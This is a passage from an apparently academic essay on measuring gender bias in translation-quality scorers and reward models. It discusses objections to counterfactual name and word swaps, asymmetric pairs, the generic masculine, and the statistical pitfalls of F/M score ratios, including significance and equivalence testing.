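The requirement in premise 2 is called modularity. Interventions in a causal model depend on it because they replace one equation and keep the rest. Kohler-Hausmann stresses that the objection is theoretical. Experimenters can easily change the signs of race on an application, but in her view, treating those signs as the whole of race mistakes what race is.

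The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish between what causes a thing and what makes it up. A thrown rock causes a window to break, whereas hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule. They argue that Sunday Mass and the role of the pope are similarly part of what Catholicism is. If all Catholics started going to synagogue on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would mean something different, and we couldn't assume it would still have the same effects. One Catholic can skip Mass without changing what being Catholic means, because the argument is about the category, not each member.

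Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to the Berkeley admissions case, where a causal model would include an arrow from sex to choice of department. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. Asking how sex would affect admission if men and women applied to mathematics at equal rates therefore means imagining a society where sex has a different meaning, and the answer may reveal little about discrimination in our own.

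They defend premise 3 with an example about earlobes. Rejecting applicants for having attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but not wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because society attaches no importance to earlobes. They conclude that the social practices surrounding sex must be part of the category itself. But those practices could explain why unequal treatment is wrong without being necessary for detecting it. A tester can establish that a scorer gives two texts different scores before addressing what makes this wrong.

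In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) focus mainly on race but say that similar arguments apply to gender with some modifications. Even if someone's gender could change, the tester would have to decide which other facts to hold fixed, and Kasirzadeh and Smart see no neutral standard for doing so.

Mossé and colleagues discuss a US Supreme Court case that illustrates the difficulty. An employer fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Mossé and colleagues also imagine a hiring experiment in which a male and a female actor have matching résumés and both wear skirts and makeup, so that only gender differs. If the employer rejects the man, social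 norms about clothing may still be the reason. Whether to keep the word "women's" in Adam's résumé is the same kind of choice. Kasirzadeh and Smart want testers to state such choices beforehand, along with what they take the social category to be.

### Swapping words or perceptions instead

Garg and colleagues anticipated the objection. They reply that the intervention is well defined because they change identity words in a text, such as *candidato* to *candidata*, and not anyone's actual identity. This reply works, but it means that the result concerns only a scorer's response to words and not counterfactual fairness in the original sense. This matters little for a QE scorer, since the test was about words to begin with. For a résumé scorer, however, the test leaves out the career gap and everything else that gender may have shaped.

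Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceptions of a trait such as race or sex instead of the trait itself. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, adds that the effect naturally starts when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Anything that happened earlier counts as background, so a tester who changes Anna's name to Adam keeps her career gap in the résumé. An automated scorer has no such moment, but the tester can use the moment when the résumé enters the program.

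This approach gives the name swap a clear purpose, but the test then cannot detect earlier disadvantages that the scorer passes on. The approach has also drawn objections. Kusner and colleagues defended treating race as a cause partly because experimenters can vary how people perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart respond that there is no agreed perception of race, so the tester still has to say what race is. Mossé and colleagues argue that the problem recurs because how people perceive race depends on how they perceive names, education and other features. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question the common practice of equating an effect of perceived race with discrimination.

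Mossé and colleagues also cite evidence that a racially distinctive name affects how people read an applicant's university, hometown and work history. Gender could work the same way. A reader may assume that Anna took two years off to care for a child and that Adam took two years off to travel, even if the résumé gives no reason. Swapping the name can therefore change how a reader or scorer interprets words that the tester left alone, and a swap test includes that change in the effect of the name.

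In their reply to the critics, they accept that gender may consist partly of such features, and they compare it to a colour. A bird that has learned to peck at red objects pecks at both crimson and scarlet ones. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, but it still makes sense to say that the bird pecks because the object is red, since every shade of red has the same effect. Similarly, gender could summarise many more specific features, and a tester would change gender by changing some of them.

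For this to work, different ways of changing gender must have roughly the same effect on the outcome, a condition that Mossé and colleagues call causal consistency. The invented résumé scorer doesn't meet this condition, because changing the name has no effect on the score and removing "women's" adds two points. A tester would have to report the two effects separately or justify a way of combining them.

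Mossé and colleagues concede that this involves value judgements about which features belong to the category and how closely their effects must agree. They add that equal scores for two résumés are evidence of no discrimination only if one assumes that no other comparison matters. Anna's résumé gets the same score under the name Adam, but she could have gained two points by leaving out the word "women's".

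## Which pairs should receive equal scores

The two versions in a well-made gender pair may still deserve different scores. In the United States, for example, the military draft applies to men but not to women. A student's statement that the law allows the government to draft men is correct, but it becomes false if "men" is changed to "women". A scorer that gave both versions the same score would have a ratio of 1, but at least one of the scores would be wrong.

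The draft example comes from *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 count identical treatment of groups as correct. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) warns that forcing models to treat groups identically can cause serious factual errors.

### Asymmetric counterfactuals

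Garg and colleagues call a pair an asymmetric counterfactual when its two members do not deserve the same score. Their example for toxicity scorers is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult but rarely use "straight" as one, so the first comment is more likely to be toxic. Stereotypes can also make a pair asymmetric. Telling a woman to get back to the kitchen invokes an old idea about where women belong, and telling a man the same thing doesn't.

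Forcing equal scores on a pair of comments can harm the more vulnerable group when only one of them is an insult. Suppose a scorer gives "That's so gay" 0.80 and "That's so straight" 0.10, and a website removes comments that score above 0.70. If a developer makes the scorer give both comments 0.45, the ratio is 1 but the insult stays on the site. Giving both 0.80 would remove the insult along with a harmless remark.

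Garg and colleagues therefore require equal scores only for symmetric pairs. The tester leaves asymmetric pairs out of Φ, the set of altered versions. Deciding which pairs to leave out is difficult because the size and direction of the asymmetry depend on the task and on the sensitivities of the scorer's users.

As a shortcut, they focus on comments that human raters judged non-toxic. They reason that most word swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, whereas a toxic comment may be toxic only because of the group it mentions. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because "That's so straight" is non-toxic but becomes an insult when "straight" is swapped for "gay".

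### When the source leaves gender open

When the source is gender-ambiguous, the F/M ratio should be 1, because Zaranis and colleagues and Currey and colleagues both hold that either translation is valid.

Zaranis and colleagues draw their ambiguous sentences from two datasets. They use 1,100 sentences from MT-GenEval, half about women and half about men. The professions are stereotypically female in 300 sentences, stereotypically male in 300 and neutral in 500. Because of this balance, a scorer that gave higher scores to feminine forms for nurses and masculine forms for surgeons could still have an average ratio close to 1 over the whole set, so a tester should also calculate the ratio for each type of profession.

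The other dataset is *GATE* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023). Linguists wrote or collected about 2,000 English sentences for each of Spanish, French and Italian, then translated each one with every possible combination of genders. A person counts as ambiguous only if the English doesn't specify their gender and the translation does. In "I heard the thief insult his interlocutor", the word "his" shows that the thief is a man, but "interlocutor" could be translated as *il suo interlocutore* or *la sua interlocutrice*. Zaranis and colleagues use the sentences with one ambiguous person, roughly 1,500 per language.

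Some source sentences unintentionally indicate gender. Currey and colleagues excluded common first names but kept surnames, and one of their sentences is "Hasanova was the chief brigadier in 1970". The ending *-ova* marks the surname as a woman's, so the feminine translation is better even without the preceding text. If a scorer still gives the masculine translation a higher score, that is stronger evidence of bias than usual.

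*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) reports that about half of MT-GenEval's source sentences mention other people of unspecified gender whom the annotators didn't mark. If both translations put these people in the masculine, only the feminine version mixes genders. Mixing is usually fine, but Rarrick and colleagues labelled 94 French examples in which giving linked people different genders would sound unnatural.

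Individual words can also make a pair unequal. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2026) gives the Russian word for "doctor" as an example. The masculine is *vrach*, and the feminine *vrachikha* is rude, so Russian speakers call women *vrach* too, sometimes with a feminine verb. A scorer would be right to mark down *vrachikha*, so a fair pair would use *vrach* in both versions and change only the verb.

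Someone might also argue that the more likely gender should receive the higher score. Research on translation systems does compare their output with real-world data. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) used Google Translate to translate Hungarian sentences with gender-neutral pronouns into English. They compared the resulting English pronouns with the share of women in each occupation and with a survey of which jobs Hungarians see as feminine or masculine.

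Employment statistics are a reasonable standard for a system that has to choose one form for each sentence, but a scorer can give both forms the same score. Even if the statistics were the right standard for a scorer, ratios should be above 1 in occupations where most workers are women, so the statistics couldn't justify scoring the masculine form higher in every occupation.

The standard also depends on what a scorer is for. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested which of two sentences a language model assigns a higher probability. They expected no preference only if both sentences were correct and contained no words that occur much more often near "he" or near "she". Even for "We appreciate that he's here" and its counterpart with "she", 22 of 28 models assigned the "he" version a higher probability. The word-frequency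 condition makes sense for a language model, which learns to predict common text. But a QE scorer is supposed to judge whether a translation is right, and *la cirujana* is a correct translation of "the surgeon" even if it rarely appears in print.

### When the source states the gender

The two translations in a pair should receive different scores when the source specifies gender, because only one translation is correct. The F/M ratio should be above 1 if the source contains "she" and below 1 if it contains "he".

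Zaranis and colleagues also report a second ratio for explicit sources, which is easy to confuse with the first:

- **Same-source ratio:** the score of the feminine translation ÷ the score of the masculine translation, with both scored against one source.
- **Own-source ratio:** the score of the feminine translation against a feminine source ÷ the score of the masculine translation against a masculine source.

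The own-source ratio should equal 1 because it compares two correct translations. Each translation needs its own English source, so Zaranis and colleagues use the part of MT-GenEval in which the gender changes in the English as well as in the translation. Its test set has 300 pairs. Translators made the second translation by editing the first to fit the rewritten English sentence, which avoids differences unrelated to gender.

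An own-source ratio of 1 can hide a strong preference for the masculine. Suppose a scorer rates two Spanish translations, *La bibliotecaria perdió sus llaves* and *El bibliotecario perdió sus llaves*, against each of two sources:

| Source | Feminine translation | Masculine translation | Same-source ratio | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The librarian lost her keys | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 | Above 1 |
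| The librarian lost his keys | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Below 1 |

The correct translations both score 0.80, so the own-source ratio is exactly 1. Yet the scorer gives the masculine translation the higher score in both rows, including the one where it is wrong. The own-source ratio does not reflect this because it excludes the scores of the incorrect translations.

Zaranis and colleagues count an error whenever the wrong form scores at least as high as the right one. They then divide the error rate on feminine sources by the error rate on masculine sources to get the error-rate ratio. If a scorer makes 30 errors on 300 feminine sources and 15 on 300 masculine ones, the ratio is 10% ÷ 5%, or 2. The target is 1, but the error rates should also be low, since a scorer that was wrong half the time for both genders would also have a ratio of 1.

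Staliūnaitė and colleagues set similar standards for translation systems. A system should favour the correct form when the source makes the gender clear and assign more even probabilities when it doesn't. In their preliminary tests, systems tended to assign more even probabilities for explicit sources than for ambiguous ones. Using a target ratio of 1 for all sources would not reveal this failure.

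### Gender-neutral translations

A translator can sometimes avoid choosing a gender. In Italian, "pensioners" can be the masculine *i pensionati* or *le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people"). The noun *persona* is grammatically feminine whoever it refers to, so the second phrase doesn't reveal anyone's gender.

*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) presents mGeNTE, a dataset of such translations. It has 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament for each of Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half are gender-ambiguous and half gender-explicit. Each sentence comes with a gendered translation from the parliamentary records and a neutral one by a professional translator.

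For the ambiguous half in Italian, Spanish and German, Zaranis and colleagues divide the neutral translation's score by the gendered translation's score. They say this ratio should be at least 1, and ideally higher, because neutral translations are inclusive and keep the meaning accurate.

If the gendered and neutral translations are both accurate, accuracy alone supports only equal scores. Scoring the neutral version higher requires another premise. One possibility is that a gendered translation is less faithful because it adds information the source doesn't contain. Another is that including everyone is part of a translation's quality, but this is a value judgement that someone who wants a QE scorer to rate only meaning and grammar could reject. Savoldi and colleagues say that their neutral wordings are not meant to be prescriptive, and they describe other approaches that introduce new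 word forms to make non-binary people more visible.

Neutral wording often changes more than gender, as Zaranis and colleagues acknowledge. One Spanish translator rendered "Pensioners are in favour" as *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* ("There are pensioners who are in favour"), a weaker claim that a scorer could reasonably mark down. There is also rarely one obvious neutral version. When three translators worked on the same sentences, their wording was identical in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. A neutral version that scores lower may therefore be a worse translation for reasons unrelated to gender.

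The ratio also depends on which gendered translation is compared with the neutral one. Savoldi and colleagues note that the gendered words in the ambiguous half are mostly masculine forms for people of mixed or unknown gender. Suppose a scorer gives the masculine version 0.84, the neutral version 0.82 and the feminine version 0.80. The ratio of the neutral score to the masculine score is 0.98, and the ratio of the neutral score to the feminine score is 1.03. Comparing only the neutral and masculine versions would suggest that the scorer penalizes neutral wording, even though it scores neutral wording above feminine wording.

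When the source makes a person's gender explicit, Savoldi and colleagues expect a gendered translation. If the English refers to a commissioner as "he", replacing *il Commissario* with "the member of the Commission" removes information from the source, so the neutral version should not score higher.

### The masculine as the generic form

There is a grammatical objection to the target of 1 for ambiguous sources. Rarrick and colleagues explain that standard Spanish, French and Italian use the masculine when the speaker doesn't know a person's gender or when a mixed group includes at least one man. Under this convention, a masculine form can include women, but a feminine form excludes men. *FairTranslate* (2025) traces the idea of a neutral masculine in French partly to the recommendations of the Académie française, which issues guidance on the language. If the convention is right, only a feminine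 translation adds information to an ambiguous source, so a ratio below 1 could reflect good judgement about usage.

The dispute affects how researchers interpret the same result. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that two language models chose the masculine about 85% of the time when the source gave no clue to gender. The paper treats this preference as bias on the grounds that neither form is correct in such cases. Someone who accepts the convention could say the models were mostly following the rules.

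The objection is most convincing for groups. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) includes a Spanish sentence about the reputation of *los parisinos*, the people of Paris. The feminine *las parisinas* would normally mean Parisian women. If the English source used "Parisians", a higher score for the masculine would be reasonable.

The objection is weaker when a sentence is about a particular person, such as the librarian run over by a car. A translator who doesn't know the librarian's gender may follow the convention and write *el bibliotecario*, but readers will probably picture a man, which misleads them if the librarian is a woman. The objection therefore has less force for MT-GenEval, whose ambiguous sentences each concern one individual, than for mGeNTE, which has many plural nouns for groups.

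Rarrick and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of case. They asked their linguists to label sentences that don't refer to a definite person, such as "Where can I find a good doctor?", so that users who follow the convention strictly could exclude them. The linguists applied the label consistently only in Italian, to 229 sentences. Rarrick and colleagues still wanted feminine versions of most such sentences, because critics had argued that the generic masculine makes people think of men.

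Grammatical conventions for unknown gender also can't explain every preference for the masculine. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) found that translation systems often chose the masculine for stereotypically male professions even when the source used "she". Zaranis and colleagues likewise found that most QE scorers made more errors on feminine sources than on masculine ones.

A preference that came only from the convention should also be similar across occupations. Murillo and colleagues had 15 systems translate Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish, and 14 of them also translated it into French. In the Basque Country, women make up 96.5% of housekeepers, but the systems used the masculine in Spanish roughly 85% of the time, about 24 times men's share of the job. The convention could explain this, but several systems mostly used the feminine for nurses, which a stereotype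 explains and the convention doesn't. A tester could look for the same pattern in a QE scorer by comparing its ratios for nurses and surgeons.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of a target of 1 can accept that the masculine is grammatical and still argue that a scorer shouldn't prefer it.

One reply is that readers don't treat the masculine as neutral. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025), a study of the generic masculine in language models, cites experiments on how people interpret such forms in French, German and Italian. According to the title of one French experiment, there are more women in *joggeur-euses*, a form that includes both endings, than in *joggeurs*. If readers of *joggeurs* imagine fewer women, the masculine adds information about gender, even if grammar books call it neutral. Its claimed advantage then shrinks or disappears.

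A scorer's preference for masculine forms can also cause harm, even when the masculine is grammatically acceptable. If biased scorers make feminine forms rarer in translations, women become less visible and, as Zaranis and colleagues argue, have to spend more time and effort correcting gender errors.

Norms for gendered language are also changing. Savoldi and colleagues cite European Parliament guidelines that support gender-neutral language, and Rarrick and colleagues mention experiments with new neutral forms. A scorer trained on older translations and ratings may still penalise wording that many readers now accept. But usage varies between countries and communities, and a scorer that rewarded forms its readers found strange would not be measuring quality for them.

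Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive tests, which concern facts, from normative tests, which depend on values that the tester should state. Linguists can study descriptive questions about Spanish, such as whether *las parisinas* can refer to a mixed group or whether readers of *el bibliotecario* picture a man. Surveys of usage can inform but not settle normative questions, such as whether a scorer should reward an accepted convention that makes women less visible or whether inclusiveness should raise a translation's score.

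Testers can make their results depend less on the normative questions by reporting scores for sentences about particular people separately from scores for generic ones. Readers can then exclude the 229 labelled Italian sentences if they accept the generic masculine, or include them if they don't. If the ratio is well below 1 either way, the generic masculine can't fully explain it.

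## How the ratio behaves as a number

Premise 3 is that the F/M ratio reflects any difference between the two scores. How large a difference looks in the ratio depends on where zero is on the scorer's scale, and averaging can cancel out differences in opposite directions.

### Where the scale has its zero

A ratio of two measurements is meaningful if zero means none of the thing measured. A 20-metre rope is twice as long as a 10-metre rope in any unit. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

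MetricX, a family of QE scorers from Google, predicts how bad a translation's errors are, from 0 (no errors) to 25 (the maximum). Zaranis and colleagues wanted higher numbers to mean better translations, as with their other scorers, so they converted each prediction to 1 − error/25.

Suppose MetricX predicts an error of 2.5 for the feminine version and 2.0 for the masculine one. Dividing the raw errors gives 1.25. The converted scores are 0.90 and 0.92, and their ratio is 0.978. The same two predictions therefore make the feminine version look 25% worse or about 2% worse, depending on which ratio is used. If the error scale ran to 100 instead of 25, the ratio of converted scores would be 0.995.

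The reason is clear if the ratio is written as

F/M ratio = 1 − (M − F)/M

where F and M are the two scores. The gap M − F stays the same if someone adds a constant to both scores, but the M underneath it grows, so the ratio moves towards 1. Scores of 0.80 and 0.84 give 0.952. Adding 1 to both gives 0.978, and subtracting 0.6 from both gives 0.833.

Good translations have few errors, so their converted MetricX scores are close to 1, and so are the ratios between them. An error score of 0.50 is twice as large as one of 0.25, yet the ratio of the converted scores is 0.99. Zaranis and colleagues found that MetricX was generally the closest to parity of the scorers they tested. They suggest that its training data made it less sensitive to small edits, but the conversion may also have contributed.

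Czarnowska and colleagues warn that relative comparisons are hard to interpret without the original scores. They can make a tiny gap between low scores look large and a substantial gap between high scores look small. Suppose a scorer picks the wrong gender form for 2% of feminine sources and 1% of masculine ones. The ratio of error rates is 2, but the ratio of correct-choice rates, 98% to 99%, is 0.99.

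This is one reason score ratios and error-rate ratios can't be compared by size. For sources that reveal gender within the sentence, Zaranis and colleagues report an average own-source ratio of 0.997 for CometKiwi 22 and an error-rate ratio of 1.70. The own-source ratio leaves out the incorrect translations, so 0.997 alone gives little indication that the scorer made many more errors on feminine sources.

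### Negative scores

Some scorers return negative numbers. Filandrianos and colleagues report scores between −12.494 and −4.234 for MetricX-25, a later version of MetricX, and two of their other nine scorers also have ranges entirely below zero. Higher is still better on these scales, so −4 is better than −5. If the feminine version gets −5 and the masculine version −4, the ratio is 1.25, which could be misread as favouring the feminine version even though the masculine version scored higher.

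Score ranges that include zero cause more trouble. The scores of a baseline called sentinel-cand run from −0.237 to 0.339. If the masculine version scores exactly 0, the ratio is undefined, and if it scores close to 0, the ratio can be very large. Suppose 999 pairs in a test set have a ratio of exactly 1, and one pair has a feminine score of −0.2 and a masculine score of 0.001. That pair's ratio is −200, which brings the average over all 1,000 pairs down to 0.799 and makes it look as if the feminine versions receive a 20% penalty.

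Subtracting the scores, as Filandrianos and colleagues do, avoids these problems.

### Scorers trained on comparisons

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a scorer that learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Its scores have no fixed zero at all. According to Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model of such choices. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

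P = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The predicted probabilities of people's choices depend only on the difference r₁ − r₂. Adding a constant c to both scores leaves them unchanged, because (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit people's actual choices as well as possible, so the choices don't determine c.

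The F/M ratio changes with c, the constant added to every score. Suppose a reward model scores a feminine answer 2.0 and a masculine one 2.5, a ratio of 0.80. An equally good reward model could add 10 to each score, which makes the ratio 0.96, or subtract 2.25, which makes it −1. All three versions predict that 62% of people would prefer the masculine answer.

To get a meaningful ratio from these scorers, the tester has to exponentiate the scores first. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) explains that the exponentiated values are fixed up to a constant factor, which cancels when one value is divided by another. In the example, exp(2.0) ÷ exp(2.5) is 0.61 for any value of c, and this is the predicted odds that a person prefers the feminine answer.

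Even subtraction can fail when gender appears in the prompt rather than the answer. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates a result from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that two reward models imply the same preferences if their scores differ only by a function of the prompt. Each prompt can therefore add its own constant to the scores. If a tester asks a medical question once about a woman and once about a man, part of the gap between the two replies' scores may come from these constants.

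Demir and colleagues deal with this by scoring both replies under the same prompt. They take the reply to the question about the man, change its gendered words to refer to a woman, and score it under the woman's prompt alongside her original reply. Any constant attached to her prompt shifts both scores equally. They then repeat the comparison under the man's prompt.

QE scorers trained to predict human ratings on a fixed scale don't have this free constant, so a tester should find out how a scorer was trained before dividing its scores.

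### How averages hide or inflate a gap

Suppose a scorer gives the feminine version of one pair 0.9 and the masculine version 0.8, then reverses those scores for another pair. It responds strongly to gender in both pairs, but the average feminine score and the average masculine score are both 0.85.

The average F/M ratio for these pairs is (1.125 + 0.889)/2, or about 1.007, which seems to favour the feminine slightly. Dividing the masculine score by the feminine one also gives an average of 1.007, which seems to favour the masculine. This happens because a gap in one direction raises the ratio by 0.125, while the same gap in the other direction lowers it by only 0.111.

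The distortion is negligible when the gaps are small, but it adds about 0.005 to the average when they are around 10% in both directions. The average own-source ratios that Zaranis and colleagues report are all within 0.012 of 1, so an error of 0.005 could matter.

Cancellation occurs in real scorers too. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models on pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Leading models preferred the anti-stereotypical version for race and religion but the stereotypical one for gender and profession. These preferences offset each other, so the overall bias scores were near zero.

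Averages of error-rate ratios can instead make a disparity look larger than it is. Zaranis and colleagues tested CometKiwi 22 on sources in which the preceding sentence reveals the person's gender, and also gave the scorer a translation of that sentence. They report an average error-rate ratio of 6.68 over eight languages, but the average error rates were 0.28 for feminine sources and 0.10 for masculine ones, a ratio of only 2.8.

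The figure of 6.68 gives every language equal weight, including those where the ratio is large because the scorer made few errors on masculine sources. Suppose the error rates are 20% and 2% in one language and 40% and 40% in another. The ratios are 10 and 1, which average 5.5, but the average error rates are 30% and 21%, which give a ratio of 1.43.

For CometKiwi 22, the ratios in the eight languages were:

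| Language | Error-rate ratio |
|---|---|
| Russian | 10.82 |
| Spanish | 9.07 |
| French | 8.99 |
| Italian | 8.28 |
| Portuguese | 7.36 |
| German | 6.64 |
| Hindi | 1.51 |
| Arabic | 0.81 |

Inverting each ratio before averaging gives 0.33, which would mean about 3.0 times as many errors on feminine sources, compared with 6.68 when the ratios are averaged directly. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 5.1. All three figures are calculated correctly from the same results, but none describes the pattern well. The scorer made at least six times as many errors on feminine sources in six languages, but the disparity was small in Hindi and reversed in Arabic. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend reporting results for each group whenever possible, and the same advice applies to languages.

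Error-rate ratios are also unstable when errors are rare. Two errors on feminine sources and seven on masculine ones give a ratio of 0.29. One more error on a feminine source would raise it to 0.43, and if the scorer made no errors on masculine sources, the ratio would be undefined.

### Alternatives to the ratio

The table shows several other ways to compare the scores, using four invented pairs. The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the F/M ratio. The share of range is the absolute difference divided by 0.80, the distance between the lowest and highest scores in the table.

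| Pair | F | M | F/M ratio | Log-ratio | Signed difference (F − M) | Absolute difference | Share of range | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.889 | −0.118 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 12.5% | M |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 | +0.118 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 12.5% | F |
| C | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.975 | −0.025 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.5% | M |
| D | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.833 | −0.182 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.5% | M |
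| Average | 0.645 | 0.655 | 0.956 | −0.052 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 7.5% | F wins 25% |

The average ratio is as low as 0.956 mainly because of pair D, where the gap is only 0.02 but both scores are low. Without D, the average would be 0.996. Dividing the average feminine score by the average masculine score gives 0.985, because pair D then has little effect on the result.

Log-ratios treat the two directions equally, so pairs A and B cancel exactly. Like ratios, they need positive scores, depend on where zero lies and give pair D a lot of weight.

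The signed difference works with negative scores and doesn't change if a constant is added to every score. It also shows which gender the scorer favours. But pairs A and B cancel here as well. A difference of −0.01 also means little to a reader who doesn't know the scale, because the same gap would be −1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Absolute differences can't cancel, so their average of 0.06 shows a much larger response to the swap than the signed average of −0.01 does. It doesn't show which gender benefits, and it is above zero for any scorer whose scores fluctuate at all. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend including at least one signed measure, and found that only two of the fifteen measures they could apply to more than two groups were signed.

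Dividing by the range lets a tester compare scorers with different scales, as Filandrianos and colleagues do, but the result depends heavily on which range the tester uses. If the table left out pair D, the scores would run only from 0.78 to 0.90, and the average share of range would rise from 7.5% to 61%. Filandrianos and colleagues don't always know a scorer's theoretical limits, so they use the lowest and highest values observed on their test set. They report an average difference of 104.29% of the range for a scorer called UvA-MT. An average gap can't exceed the range of the scores, so the stated range must be narrower than that of the individual scores. The ranking of scorers on this measure therefore needs caution.

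The share of pairs won depends only on which score in each pair is higher. It stays the same under any conversion that keeps the scores in order, so it can compare scorers with unrelated scales. Ghazaryan and Dönmez use it because each reward model defines its own scale. They express it as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of pairs that one version wins. If the feminine version wins 25% of pairs, its log-odds are −1.10, and an even split gives 0.

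This measure gives a gap of 0.0001 the same weight as a gap of 0.10. Ghazaryan and Dönmez count a tie as a win for the second version, which makes little difference if a scorer rarely produces ties. But if a language model gives both versions the same score in most pairs, this rule would create an apparent preference for the second version, so a tester should report ties separately.

No single column fully describes the scorer in the table. The signed difference shows a slight average preference for the masculine version, while the absolute difference shows much larger differences within individual pairs. The share of pairs won shows that the masculine preference is common.

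### Testing for a difference from 1

An average ratio of 0.997 might reflect a real preference or the particular sentences in the test set. Zaranis and colleagues use a one-sample t-test to decide whether an average ratio differs from 1. The test subtracts 1 from the average and divides the result by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the pairs' ratios divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Researchers usually call the difference statistically significant if the final value is above about 2 or below about -2.

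The same small preference can be statistically insignificant in a small test set but highly significant in a larger one. Suppose the average ratio is 0.997 and the standard deviation is 0.05. With 300 pairs, the average is 1.0 standard error below 1, which is not significant. With 1,100 pairs it is 2.0 standard errors below, just past the usual threshold, and with 8,771 pairs it is 5.6. The test sets in Zaranis et al. and Filandrianos et al. have these sizes.

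Filandrianos and colleagues found a significant difference for every scorer and language they analysed. With so many pairs, even a small difference can be significant, so this shows that the scorers respond to gender but not that the response is large. Czarnowska and colleagues likewise note that a significance test measures how surprising a gap would be if there were no bias, not how big the gap is.

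For error-rate ratios, Zaranis and colleagues use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new test sets from the original pairs and recalculates the result. Both methods address uncertainty about the choice of sentences. Most QE scorers always give the same score for the same input, so the scorer itself adds no randomness. A tester who pools translations of one text into several languages should draw whole texts rather than single pairs, because the translations are not independent.

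Running many tests also produces some false alarms. Eleven scorers and eight languages make 88 tests, and at the usual 5% level about four would be significant even if no scorer had any bias. False alarms can't explain a significant result for almost every scorer, but they could explain isolated significant results.

### Testing for equality

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish that the ratio is 1. The sample may just have been too small, as Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. They studied insurance prices, where regulators want firms to show that they don't discriminate, and argue for equivalence testing instead.

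An equivalence test assumes the opposite, that the disparity is too large, and checks whether the data rule this out. The tester first chooses a margin, meaning the largest acceptable disparity. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, a scorer passes if the 90% confidence interval for its average ratio lies entirely inside the margin. Huang and Hooker use three verdicts: pass if the interval is inside, fail if it is entirely outside, and insufficient information if it overlaps an end.

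Here are three invented scorers tested against a margin of 0.99 to 1.01:

| Scorer | Average ratio | 90% interval | Significantly different from 1? | Equivalence verdict | Tightest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.997 | 0.995–0.999 | Yes | Pass | ±0.005 |
| Q | 0.997 | 0.985–1.009 | No | Insufficient information | ±0.015 |
| R | 0.985 | 0.982–0.988 | Yes | Fail | ±0.018 |

Scorer P gives detectably higher scores to the masculine versions, but the difference is small enough to pass. Scorer Q shows no significant difference, yet its data are compatible with a ratio as low as 0.985. Relying only on significance tests would pass Q and fail P, although the evidence for near-equality is stronger for P. Scorer Q would need about three times as many pairs to pass if its average stayed at 0.997.

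The last column follows *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of language models that reports the tightest margin its data support instead of a chosen one. For a ratio, this is the distance from 1 plus 1.645 standard errors. Readers can compare the result with the margin they consider acceptable.

Choosing a margin is otherwise difficult. Huang and Hooker use 0.80, a standard limit in discrimination audits, which allows price ratios from 0.80 to 1.25, or log-ratios within ±0.223. They also limit the gap in dollars, and a firm must meet both limits. Their ratio limit would be useless for many translation scorers. If every score lies between 0.75 and 0.90, no pair can have a ratio below 0.83, so the scorer would meet the limit however strongly it favoured the masculine. A sensible margin for a QE scorer depends on how much a small gap in scores affects which translations people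 keep.

*Relative Bias* (2025) derives its margin from how much a set of baseline language models vary. This is practical for finding a model that stands out, but it can't show that a model is fair, because a scorer as biased as the baselines could fall within the margin.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, set their margins at the gaps a previous study had published. They asked five language models to judge applications that differed only in the applicant's name, mainly to test for racial bias. On a five-point rating scale, the margin was 0.090 points, and their data ruled out any gap above 0.084. The data also ruled out a gap of the published size for rankings of job applicants, but were too imprecise to do so for loans and medical triage. Reporting all these results as "no bias found" would have hidden that difference.

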